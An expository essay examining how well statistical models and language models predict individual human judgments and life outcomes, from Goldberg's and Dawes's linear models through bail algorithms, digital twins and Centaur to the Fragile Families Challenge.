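A small example shows how much removing noise can improve predictions. A head teacher uses pupils' files to predict who will pass an exam. Each file favours one answer, which is right 80 percent of the time. She reads the files well, but one time in four a passing mood leads her to give the opposite answer. She is therefore right 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65 percent of the time. If she judged each file several times, far enough apart for her lapses to be independent, and went with the majority, her accuracy would rise towards 80 percent as the number of judgments grew.

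| How she decides | Follows the evidence | Right |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 75% | 65% |
| Majority of three readings | 84% | 71% |
| Majority of nine readings | 95% | 77% |
| A model that always gives her usual answer | 100% | 80% |

She gains 15 points without learning anything new about the pupils. But no number of readings will take her past 80 percent, because her usual answer is right only that often. Consistency can even make her less accurate. If her usual answer were right only 40 percent of the time for some group of pupils, her lapses would raise her score there to 45 percent, and the model would lower it back to 40 by removing them.

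### Random weights

If a model of a judge works by keeping his expertise and removing his noise, then his weights should predict better than random weights. Dawes reported a test of this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He and Bernard Corrigan put the facts on a common scale and made each one count in the sensible direction, so that better test scores, for example, always raised the predicted grade. They then chose the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each problem. They also tried giving every fact the same weight.

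| Correlation with the outcome | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Students' grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

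Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights or better, and equal weights beat both. The exact weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same facts tend to rank people similarly. For instance, if X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". The experts contributed mostly by choosing the facts and knowing whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

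This gives some support to the premise that people are simple, since a sum that anyone could do on paper predicted outcomes better than trained judges did. But it accounted for only a modest part of the variation in those outcomes. A dean told Dawes that his formula's correlation of 0.4 with later success was not really better than the admissions committee's 0.2, because "Twice nothing is nothing." Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, and Dawes replied that 16 percent is better than 4 percent. He was more struck by the dean's assumption that somebody could predict the other 84 percent, since the students were about 20 years old and their careers would depend a good deal on luck.

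### How an imitator can surpass the people it imitates

Goldberg's models imitated people, and language models largely do the same, because they learn by predicting text that people have written. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, gives five reasons, beginning with the removal of noise, why an imitator can outperform the people it imitates.

The second is specialisation. People mostly write about what they know, so a system that predicts the likely answer to a question will answer one about fish like a fish biologist and a legal one like a lawyer. This fails where the people who write most about a topic are the least accurate, so a system asked about astrology may answer like an astrologer. Third, the system can combine knowledge that no single person has. If one person has learned how age affects reoffending and another has learned how employment affects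 it, a system that imitates both can make a prediction that needs both facts.

Cunningham's fourth reason is that a system may start from different assumptions than people do about which patterns are likely. A model trained on old astronomical records might pick up a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. The last reason is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot state. Most people can tell whether a speech moves them but could not write a moving one. A system that has learned their reactions can search many possible speeches for the one they would rate highest.

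Cunningham distinguishes four meanings of "superhuman": doing better than the average person, the average of everyone's answers, the best individual, or, on each question, whoever is best at that question. He argues that an imitator can easily achieve any of the first three by removing noise and pooling expertise, but needs one of the other mechanisms to achieve the fourth.

A model that imitates human judges still repeats the mistakes they share, and Goldberg's figures suggest how much accuracy this loses. Imitating a typical psychologist gave a correlation of 0.31 with the actual diagnoses, and averaging all 29 gave 0.35. Fitting the weights to the diagnoses themselves gave 0.46. The best model of any single psychologist came close, at 0.43, but Goldberg knew of no reliable way to identify that psychologist without checking the diagnoses. A system that learns from what people went on to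 do therefore has an advantage over one that learns only from what experts said they would do.

### Personality from Facebook Likes

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) describes the best-known modern comparison of a computer with human judges. More than 86,000 volunteers filled in a 100-question personality questionnaire and shared their Facebook Likes, the pages and products they had publicly approved of. The researchers trained linear models to predict the questionnaire scores from the Likes. Friends of many of the volunteers rated them on a 10-question version.

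The computer's judgements had an average correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for the friends' judgements. Spouses were the most accurate human judges, at 0.58, and work colleagues the least accurate, at 0.27. The computer needed about 10 Likes to beat a colleague, 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse.

The computer, unlike the friends, had been trained on thousands of other people's questionnaires. The target was also a questionnaire score, and the volunteer's own answers were correct by definition, so by this measure nobody could know her better than she knew herself. The researchers partly got around this by also predicting outcomes such as drug use and political attitudes. The computer's judgements predicted most of these better than the friends' did, and some better than the volunteers' own scores did.

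Even so, personality describes what someone tends to do over many occasions. A high sociability score suggests that a woman goes to more parties than most people, but it poorly predicts whether she will go to the one on Friday. A correlation of 0.56 also accounts for only about 31 percent of the variation in the personality scores themselves.

### Bail and reoffending

Bail decisions allow a comparison of how well algorithms and judges predict what a person will do. In New York, judges decide whether an arrested person should await trial at home or in jail, and the law tells them to consider the risk that the person won't return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand of these cases. They estimated that it could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent while jailing the same number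 of people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 percent without increasing missed dates.

Nobody knows, however, whether the people in jail would have returned to court. Suppose a judge jails a defendant because of his manner, which the records don't describe. Defendants like him will be missing from the algorithm's training data, so it will underestimate the risk of releasing people with his record. Dawes had noted a similar problem with university admissions, where researchers can follow only the students who got in.

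Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by comparing lenient and stricter judges, who get their cases more or less at random. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and had the algorithm choose which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. The algorithm chose better than the stricter judges had. A model of the judges' own decisions also did better than the judges, much as in Goldberg's study.

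*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, was about as accurate as untrained people. Dressel and Farid recruited people online and showed them short descriptions of defendants from Florida, including each one's age, sex and criminal record. These people were right about 63 percent of the time, and a majority vote among 20 of them was right 67 percent of the time. COMPAS was right about 65 percent of the time, and a formula that used only age and the number of earlier convictions came within two percentage points of that. Always guessing that a defendant would not reoffend would have been right about 55 percent of the time.

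These conditions favored the humans, who learned after each answer whether they had been right. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) got nearly the same results when they repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. But algorithms predicted better than people when participants had no such feedback, which judges mostly lack too, and when both people and algorithms had more facts to use.

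### Predicting fund managers

Professional investors are a harder test of the idea that people are simple, because clients pay them for their judgement. In *Mimicking Finance*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) tried to predict whether the managers of 1,706 American mutual funds would buy, sell or hold each of their stocks in the next quarter. They trained a small neural network for each fund on 20 quarters of history and tested it on the next eight. Its inputs were the fund's past holdings, facts about the companies, what similar funds had done, and the state of the economy.

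The network was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for always guessing the manager's most common action. It therefore closed about 40 percent of the gap between that guess and perfect accuracy. The true figure may be lower. Some funds report their holdings only twice a year, and the researchers filled gaps by carrying the last known holding forward. This could make a fund falsely appear to have made no trades in some quarters, a pattern a network could easily learn.

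A basic model predicted most of the decisions of well-paid fund managers, and it did better with those who had been in the job longer or ran more funds. This appears to support the premise that people are simple. But managers were harder to predict when they had more of their own money in the fund or faced more competition, and their largest holdings were harder to predict than their small ones. They seem to have relied more on routine when less was at stake.

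The least predictable fifth of managers also got the best results, earning 0.79 percentage points more over the next four quarters than the most predictable fifth. Cohen and colleagues suggest that other traders can anticipate mechanical strategies and compete away the profit, while less predictable managers may adapt faster or know something others don't. A manager who traded by tossing coins would also be very hard to predict but would have no reason to beat his peers, so unpredictability isn't a skill in itself. But the correlation suggests that the network missed some of the most valuable decisions, so copying the 71 percent of trades it could predict would capture less than 71 percent of a good manager's value.

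### How much room is there above the judges?

When a formula beats experts who have the same information, the experts must be below the ceiling. In Goldberg's study, the ceiling was a correlation of at least about 0.46, and the typical psychologist reached 0.28. This counts against any general claim that people already predict one another about as well as anything can.

But there may be little room to improve on the judges' predictions. On the Florida defendants, a crowd of amateurs, a commercial tool and a formula using only two facts all scored between 65 and 67 percent. The most likely reason such different methods scored so similarly is that they already used most of the predictive information in a short criminal record, though they could all have missed a pattern that a more capable system might find. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that richer information could also improve predictions,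 and language models can now read interviews and messages that no earlier formula could use.

A formula can beat every human judge and still make many mistakes. Goldberg also tested a formula that adds three of the 11 test scores and subtracts two others. Its correlation of 0.44 was higher than that of any of the 29 psychologists, the best of whom reached 0.39. If the two groups of patients are equally large and the scores in each follow a bell curve with the same spread, a correlation of 0.44 means sorting about 69 percent of patients correctly, compared with about 61 percent for the typical psychologist.

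## How well does AI predict one person's choices today?

Researchers have used language models to predict many things, from political opinions to choices in games played for money. Many of the most impressive results are aggregate predictions, which concern the average or spread of a group's answers. A model can do very well at these and still be nearly useless at individual prediction, which concerns what one particular person will do.

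The best way to predict a group's choices can be a poor way to predict each member's choice, and vice versa. Suppose a caterer knows that 520 of her 1,000 conference guests will choose chicken and 480 will choose pasta, so she can order exactly the right food. If she labels 520 guests "chicken" at random and the rest "pasta", she will be right about only 501 of them on average, barely better than tossing a coin. Labelling everyone "chicken" would be right for 520 guests, but anyone who ordered food from those labels would buy no pasta.

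News reports often blur the difference between predicting a group's overall answers and predicting each person's. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, predicted the overall pattern of answers. That result doesn't show how well the model would have predicted each person's answers.

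### Predicting the results of experiments

The most quoted figure comes from Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 US survey experiments. In a typical experiment, some people read a message, others read a different one or none, and the message's effect is the difference between the groups' average answers to a question. The researchers gave GPT-4 profiles of imaginary Americans along with the message and the question, averaged its simulated answers for each version, and took the difference. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, which made them at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

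Writers often misreport this correlation as "85 percent accuracy". Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 4 and 10 points, and a model predicts 2, 8 and 20. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though every prediction is double the actual effect. *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, in the version Nature published in 2026, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants and found that GPT-4 made roughly this error, systematically overestimating the size of the effects. The economist Steve Bickley says its predictions were about twice the actual size. Human forecasters also overestimate effects, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, in the German newspaper taz.

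Someone who could perfectly predict a message's average effect still couldn't predict how each person would respond. If a message raises support by 4 points, about 4 more people in every 100 agree after reading it, but no one can tell from that figure which people it persuaded.

The correlations stayed high for studies that weren't published or posted until after GPT-4's training data ended, so exposure to the experiments during training can't explain the whole result. The correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies (large studies that test many treatments at once), but experts' pooled forecasts did no better there.

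Other tests of AI forecasts of group results have gone well on average but badly in some areas. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared AI and expert forecasts of the effects in one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, the previous model. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78 percent accuracy on 276 experiments in real-world settings, with weaker performance on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes performance on such tests as highly uneven, and worse on gender and for places outside the West.

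*The AI interviewer* summarises a replication by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 in place of the participants in 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on another factor, such as a message that persuades young people but annoys older ones. Predicting whether a message will work on a particular person, and not just on people in general, requires getting these interactions right.

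Current models can also predict how groups split on survey questions. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures the error as the share of people who would have to change their answer for the predicted split to match the real one. On questions held back from training, a model small enough to run on a laptop was off by 4.5 people in 100. A statistical model based on demographics (facts such as age, sex and education) was off by 5.1, and predicting the national figure for every group gave an error of only 5.6. On a separate set of new questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was off by 3.3 and the laptop model by 4.7.

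The national figure predicts groups' answers with an error of only 5.6, so most groups in these surveys must answer much as the whole country does. That makes groups easy to predict, but it also means that knowing someone's group does little to help predict her answer.

### Centaur and choices in the laboratory

Centaur is a model that predicts people's choices one at a time. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) built it by fine-tuning Llama, Meta's openly available language model, which means they trained it further on more specialised data. That data, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, all written out as text. Nature published the study in 2025.

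In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) classify 44 percent of the experiments as tasks where people try to earn as much reward as they can. A common one is the "bandit", in which someone repeatedly chooses between slot machines and has to learn their payouts by playing. Another 23 percent concern decisions and mental shortcuts, and 10 percent concern learning which things go together. Centaur reads the instructions and everything the person has done so far, then gives a probability for each possible next choice.

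Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants left out of its training data. Each choice is scored as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. Giving each of two options a 50 percent chance scores 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning and 0.56 for the models psychologists had designed for the particular experiments. A predictor that always gave the actual choice a probability of 64 percent would score 0.44, and one that always gave it 57 percent would score 0.56. Centaur clearly predicted better than the psychologists' models, but its predictions were still some way from certain, even though the tasks were simple and it could see the person's earlier choices.

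Centaur also predicted people's choices better than Llama did when the task changed. The researchers tested it on a familiar game with a new story (magic carpets in place of spaceships), a game with three slot machines where the training data had only two, and logic problems of a kind that Psych-101 doesn't contain.

Binz and colleagues claim that their model, Centaur, can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment described in words. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that this claim has drawn pointed criticism and that researchers disagree about what Centaur is predicting. In their critique, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits, while a person manages about seven, so it can't be remembering the way people do. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the task instructions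 or replaced them with misleading ones, Centaur did worse than with the real instructions but still often beat the psychologists' models.

The second result suggests how a model could score well without understanding the task. Someone who has pressed the left button five times in a row will probably press it again, and a program can learn that habit without information about what the buttons do. Binz and colleagues' best evidence against this explanation is that the model also succeeded on changed tasks, though some button-pressing habits would carry over to a new story too.

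*Not Even Wrong* (2025) discusses how far prediction can count as explanation in cognitive science. For predicting people, it hardly matters whether Centaur has a theory of the mind, as long as the regularities it uses also hold outside the laboratory. They may not, because few everyday choices are repeated hundreds of times under the same rules, as they can be in an experiment.

### What "85 percent" means for a named person

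*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known test on specific individuals. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their lives and their views on society. The participants also answered a long social survey, took a personality test and played five games for real money, then repeated the questions and games two weeks later. A language model was given what each person had said and had to answer as that person would. Researchers call such a model a digital twin.

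The first version of the study became famous for a figure of 85 percent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure is the twins' accuracy divided by the participants' self-consistency, which was about 81 percent. The twins were therefore right about 69 percent of the time.

The revised study uses Claude Opus 5.5 and 150 survey questions, chosen so that none repeats an interview question. When asked these questions again, people repeated 79.5 percent of their answers. The second and third columns below follow from the first.

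| Predictor | Right | Divided by self-consistency | Share of the gap closed between the commonest answer and self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | below 0 |
| The commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 with demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Opus 5.5 with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
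| A smaller language model, fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Dividing by self-consistency makes every predictor look good. Someone who knew nothing about the participants and gave the most common answer for each of them would score 75 percent. The last column is more informative, and Opus 5.5 still does well on it. Given the interview and the person's other survey answers, but not their answer to the question being predicted, it got two-thirds of the way from the score for guessing the most common answer to the person's own consistency. With demographics alone, it made almost no progress.

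However, self-consistency isn't a strict ceiling. The rule for questions with several options puts the ceiling between 79.5 and 89 percent for a predictor that knows every lasting fact about these people.

Some of the success came more from reading the interviews than from predicting choices. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews state the answer to about one question in ten and allow it to be inferred for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions that she is a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Inferring this fact about her life is useful, but it is much easier than predicting what she will decide.

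The games are closer to real choices, and the twins did much worse at them. In one game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with someone else. In others, players can cooperate or act in their own interest. On a scale from 0 to 1, Opus 5.5's predictions were off by 0.27 on average when it knew only people's demographics, and by 0.29 when it also had the interview and surveys. Predicting the group's average for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21, so there was room to do better.

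Two hours of conversation therefore didn't help the model predict what people would do with money at stake. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is involved. The twins also chose too much like a player who only wants to earn as much as possible, and more information about the person didn't correct this. The fine-tuned model reached an error of 0.24, but it did so by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone.

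### Why other digital twins do worse

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested twins on a much wider range of questions and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They recruited people from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset in which over 2,000 Americans answered more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. These people took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then predicted each person's new answers from their earlier ones.

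| What the predictor knows about the person | Closeness to the real answer (1 is perfect) | Correlation with the real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it answers at random | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing, but it is a language model | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Closeness here is 1 minus the average miss, measured as a fraction of the scale's range. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. Because wrong answers get partial credit, even random answers score 0.629. Adding hundreds of a person's answers to the demographics raised closeness by only 0.002, a difference that could easily be chance. The correlation of 0.20 means the twins accounted for about 4 percent of the variation between people on a typical question.

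An earlier test on the same dataset seemed much more encouraging, with 72 percent accuracy, or 88 percent after dividing by self-consistency. Peng and colleagues note that it didn't compare the twins with a model that knew only demographics. The test therefore couldn't show how much of the 72 percent came from knowing the person.

The results for Park's twins and Peng's differ partly because the two teams measured different things. Peng and colleagues say that the high correlations in Park's study compare one person's answers across many questions, whereas theirs compare many people's answers to one question. The first kind can be high without any knowledge of the person. Suppose nearly everyone rates "my family matters to me" at 6 or 7 out of 7 and "I enjoy filling in tax forms" at 1 or 2. A model that always predicts 6 and 1 will closely match each person's pattern, but it can't be used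 to tell whose family matters most to them. Park's own personality results show the same problem. The model given only demographics reached a correlation of 0.73, but its average error was no smaller than if it had predicted the sample average for everyone.

Peng's measure of closeness can miss progress too. Suppose two people of the same age, sex and education rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. A model with only demographics predicts 3 for both, and a model with full records predicts 3 and 5. Both models are off by 1 point on average, but only the second identifies which person feels less in control. On the study's actual version of this question, the full records raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, while closeness rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. So the records do contain information about individuals, and the twins used it well on some questions.

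The questions probably matter most. Park's survey asks about politics, religion, family and trust in institutions, topics people talk about when they tell their life story. Peng's studies mostly used new material, and personality scores help little in predicting what someone will think of an unfamiliar article.

Testing a model on familiar material can also make it look more accurate than it is. One of Peng's studies looked at the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whichever option is already selected. The twins showed the effect strongly in a classic experiment that textbooks describe but not in a newly designed one, which suggests that they were repeating the known result.

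Park and colleagues revisited two of Peng's criticisms. Peng's twins answered more like a generic language model than like the people they represented, and even more like a model given only demographics. In Park's study, twins given only demographics also matched the generic model's answers more often (75 percent) than the person's (61 percent). Twins given the interview and surveys matched the person's answers 73 percent of the time and the generic model's 64 percent. So detailed information can make a twin resemble its human, at least on questions that the information bears on.

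Twins that predict individuals better don't necessarily predict the group better. The average answer from Peng's twins differed from people's average by about a third of a standard deviation, so a whole population of twins is roughly as informative about that average as a poll of ten randomly chosen people. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, even twins given interviews and surveys exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, compared with 8.2 for twins given only demographics.

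### Predicting who will like a post

A study in *Scientific Reports* in September 2026 tested how well 27 language models predict people's reactions to social media posts, according to *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* in the Brazilian magazine Revista Bula. The researchers showed 56 made-up posts to 1,511 adults in Serbia, who said whether they would like, dislike, comment on, share or ignore each one. The models received a profile of each person and predicted that person's reactions.

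The 27 models predicted people's reactions to posts correctly 70.7 percent of the time on average, and the best model was right 76.3 percent of the time. By raw accuracy, all of them did worse than always guessing the most frequent reactions, regardless of the person or the post. That rule would have been right 79.3 percent of the time, because hardly anybody shares or comments on a given post.

As with Finley's tornado forecasts, raw accuracy hides some skill. In a second test, the models only had to predict whether someone would like or dislike the post. The best were right about 67 percent of the time, again slightly less often than if they had always said "like", since people liked nearly 70 percent of the posts. But they did identify some of the dislikes. If likes and dislikes count equally as groups, the best models scored about 65.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for a predictor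 with no information. A company showing millions of posts could make money from predictions this far above chance, but they would be a poor basis for betting on any particular click.

### Do larger models or more personal data help?

Gains in accuracy from more personal data have so far come early and then flattened, whereas the argument for superhuman prediction assumes that accuracy will keep rising as models improve and data accumulate. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80 percent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. The remaining fifth, about 24 minutes of talk, preserved three-quarters of the interview's advantage over demographics. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well, and fuller profiles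 barely helped in the Serbian study.

Adding a different kind of information can help more than adding more of the same kind. Predictions from interviews were more accurate on people's background, work and religion, while predictions from surveys were more accurate on attitudes. Combining the two gained about 3 points over either alone. None of these studies gave the model records of what people had actually done, such as their purchases, messages or movements. Such records might help where interviews failed.

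Larger models usually predict people better, but how quickly they improve depends on the task. Ziems and colleagues compared 85 small language models trained with different amounts of computing power, and then 35 larger ones with up to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Prediction improved steadily with scale on most questions about a group's opinions and on most of the choices in Psych-101. It improved more slowly when models used a person's earlier answers in a long-running American study to predict that person's answers in 2019, years after the previous round.

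On a few tasks, larger models were no better than smaller ones at matching people's aversion to risk or their tendency to apply what they have learned about rewards in one task to a similar one. Fine-tuning didn't change this in models between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The largest models compared are modest by late-2026 standards, so the result may not hold for the most capable systems.

Tests with more recent models give mixed results. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro in place of GPT-4.1 and found no overall improvement. The highest correlation from any setup, 0.23, came from GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers turned off. Twins using Centaur did worse than twins using GPT, though Peng and colleagues think Centaur's older base model or the format of their questions may explain this. In Park's study, by contrast, Opus 5.5 scored 72.8 percent, while a much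 smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 69.0 percent with the same information.

Training on the right data made more difference than model size. The smaller model rose from 69.0 to 75.2 percent and overtook Opus 5.5 after Park and colleagues fine-tuned it on other participants' answers to the same survey questions. Decision trees, an older technique that uses no language model, reached 72.6 percent after training on other participants' survey answers. Both methods require having already asked hundreds of people the same question. But training on past studies can also improve predictions for new ones, as Kolluri, Wu and colleagues showed in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* with models trained on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments.

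A more capable model might also be worse at predicting people's mistakes. Peng's twins tended to answer correctly the factual questions that their humans got wrong, and to reason more carefully than people do. To predict a mistake, a model has to work out what the person knows and answer from that knowledge alone. A superhuman system might do this very well, but getting better at mathematics or science wouldn't by itself give it that ability.

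Little is known about how these predictions compare with those of human judges. Neither Park's team nor Peng's had the participants' friends or spouses make the same predictions, so the Facebook study is still the closest to a direct comparison, though it used simple models and questionnaire scores. A useful experiment would ask a husband and a language model to predict the same set of his wife's upcoming decisions, including some with money at stake.

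Park's figures allow a rough test of Harari's weaker claim, that a machine need only know people better than they know themselves. People's answers to the survey questions matched their own answers on another occasion 79.5 percent of the time, and the best model's predictions matched 75.2 percent of the time. The comparison favours people, because they had already answered the question that the model had to predict. If models pass 79.5 percent on attitudes, they would still need to be tested on choices, where predictions based on a two-hour interview have so far been no more accurate than guessing the average.

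## Why are whole lives so hard to predict?

Digital twins predict how someone would answer a question today or a few weeks from now. A forecast of how a life will turn out has to cover years, in which parents can separate, employers can close and children can change schools. Social workers, banks and judges already act on such forecasts, and a system that managed people's lives would have to make them too.

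### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest that tested how accurate such forecasts can be. It used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the parents, the teachers and eventually the children, and had tested and observed the children at home.

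Contestants received 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 families, mostly covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. Contestants also received the outcomes for half the families, to train their algorithms. The organisers scored the predictions on other families, whose outcomes they had kept secret.

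The score was R², which compares a set of predictions with simply predicting the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of predicting the average)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and predicting the average for every child scores 0. The contest drew 160 teams, many of them using machine learning. Their best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The winning entries did only somewhat better than a regression using four facts: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, and the same or a similar outcome at age nine.

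For grades, the best R² was 0.19. Suppose grades run from 1 to 4 and predicting the average for every child typically misses the real grade by 0.70 points. An R² of 0.19 cuts the squared error by 19 percent but the typical miss by only 10 percent, to 0.63 points, because the square root of 0.81 is 0.9. If the algorithm predicts 2.9 for a particular boy, there is about a two-in-three chance that his real grade is between 2.3 and 3.5. If grades and predictions follow bell curves, the algorithm would correctly pick the better student out of two random children about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

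Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues (2019) report in *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge* that the winning entries for three of the outcomes improved on predicting the average by at most 20 percent.

A model with a low R² can still be useful when the outcome is rare. Suppose 5 percent of families face eviction, and a model correctly gives a fifth of families a 13 percent risk and everyone else a 3 percent risk. Its R² is only about 0.03. But a charity that could afford to help a fifth of the families could choose the higher-risk group and reach just over half of those heading for eviction. Of the families it helped, 87 percent would have kept their homes anyway, and the charity couldn't tell which ones.

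Prediction error depended much more on the family than on the method. Most teams did badly on the same children, typically those with unusually high or low grades. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton University (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables, and that it was too early to know which.

### Hundreds of other outcomes

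Models also do poorly on hundreds of outcomes beyond the six the organisers chose. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes at age 15 from the same study, using more than 15,000 variables from the years up to age nine. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, picked the one that did best on one set of families, and scored it on another. On the five outcomes also in the Challenge, this automated procedure did about as well as the winning entries.

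The median R² was 0.03, which means the typical error was about 1.5 percent smaller than it would have been from predicting the average every time. For 31 percent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable.

| Outcome at age 15 | R² of the chosen model | R² using a single fact |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver is married to the child's other parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
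| Child's height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Caregiver has ever smoked regularly | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Child has an asthma diagnosis | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Most of these change slowly or, like an asthma diagnosis, can't be undone. Lundberg and colleagues suggested in 2023 that life outcomes might be easier to predict when their earlier values are a good guide to later ones. Height looks like an exception in the table because the procedure chose the child's sex as its single fact. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height relative to others at age nine, the two-fact model also reached 0.62.

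Across all the outcomes, the median gain from using the full procedure instead of a single fact was 0.01. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, it was only 0.06. Predictions based on one fact were therefore nearly as accurate as those based on thousands, though for most outcomes neither was very accurate.

Parents were more predictable than teenagers, with a median R² of 0.11 against 0.02. The gap remained both for outcomes that earlier interviews had covered and for those they hadn't, so it isn't only because the study had asked parents the same questions before. Scales that combine several answers, such as one for material hardship, were also more predictable than other outcomes, at 0.06 against 0.02. Combining answers cancels some of the noise in each one, so it should be easier to predict that a girl will get good grades in general than that she will get an A in mathematics.

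These results don't show how predictable the outcomes could be. Cantrell and colleagues have so far used only 2,121 families, half of the sample, and are saving the rest for a final check. Each model could use at most 50 of the 15,000 variables. The methods were standard and didn't include language models or the newer systems pretrained on many other tables of data. The models also predicted outcomes six years ahead, and forecasts for the next few weeks or months would probably be more accurate.

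### What the algorithms missed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues held 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families to find out why the predicted grades were wrong (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They chose many of the children because their grades were far above or below the best algorithm's prediction, and the main interviewer didn't know which children those were. Because the sample favoured extreme cases, the interviews show how predictions go wrong but not how often each problem occurs.

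Some predictions failed because of events after age nine. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood with married parents in steady jobs. Then her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella got into fights, struggled in class and eventually dropped out.

A smaller change was enough to make the prediction wrong for Charles, who attended an online school. He usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him, but in the term the survey asked about, he worked in the basement and often played video games. He reported a grade average of 1.75, while the algorithm had predicted 3.15. His mother then banned him from the basement, and he said he got As in the following years.

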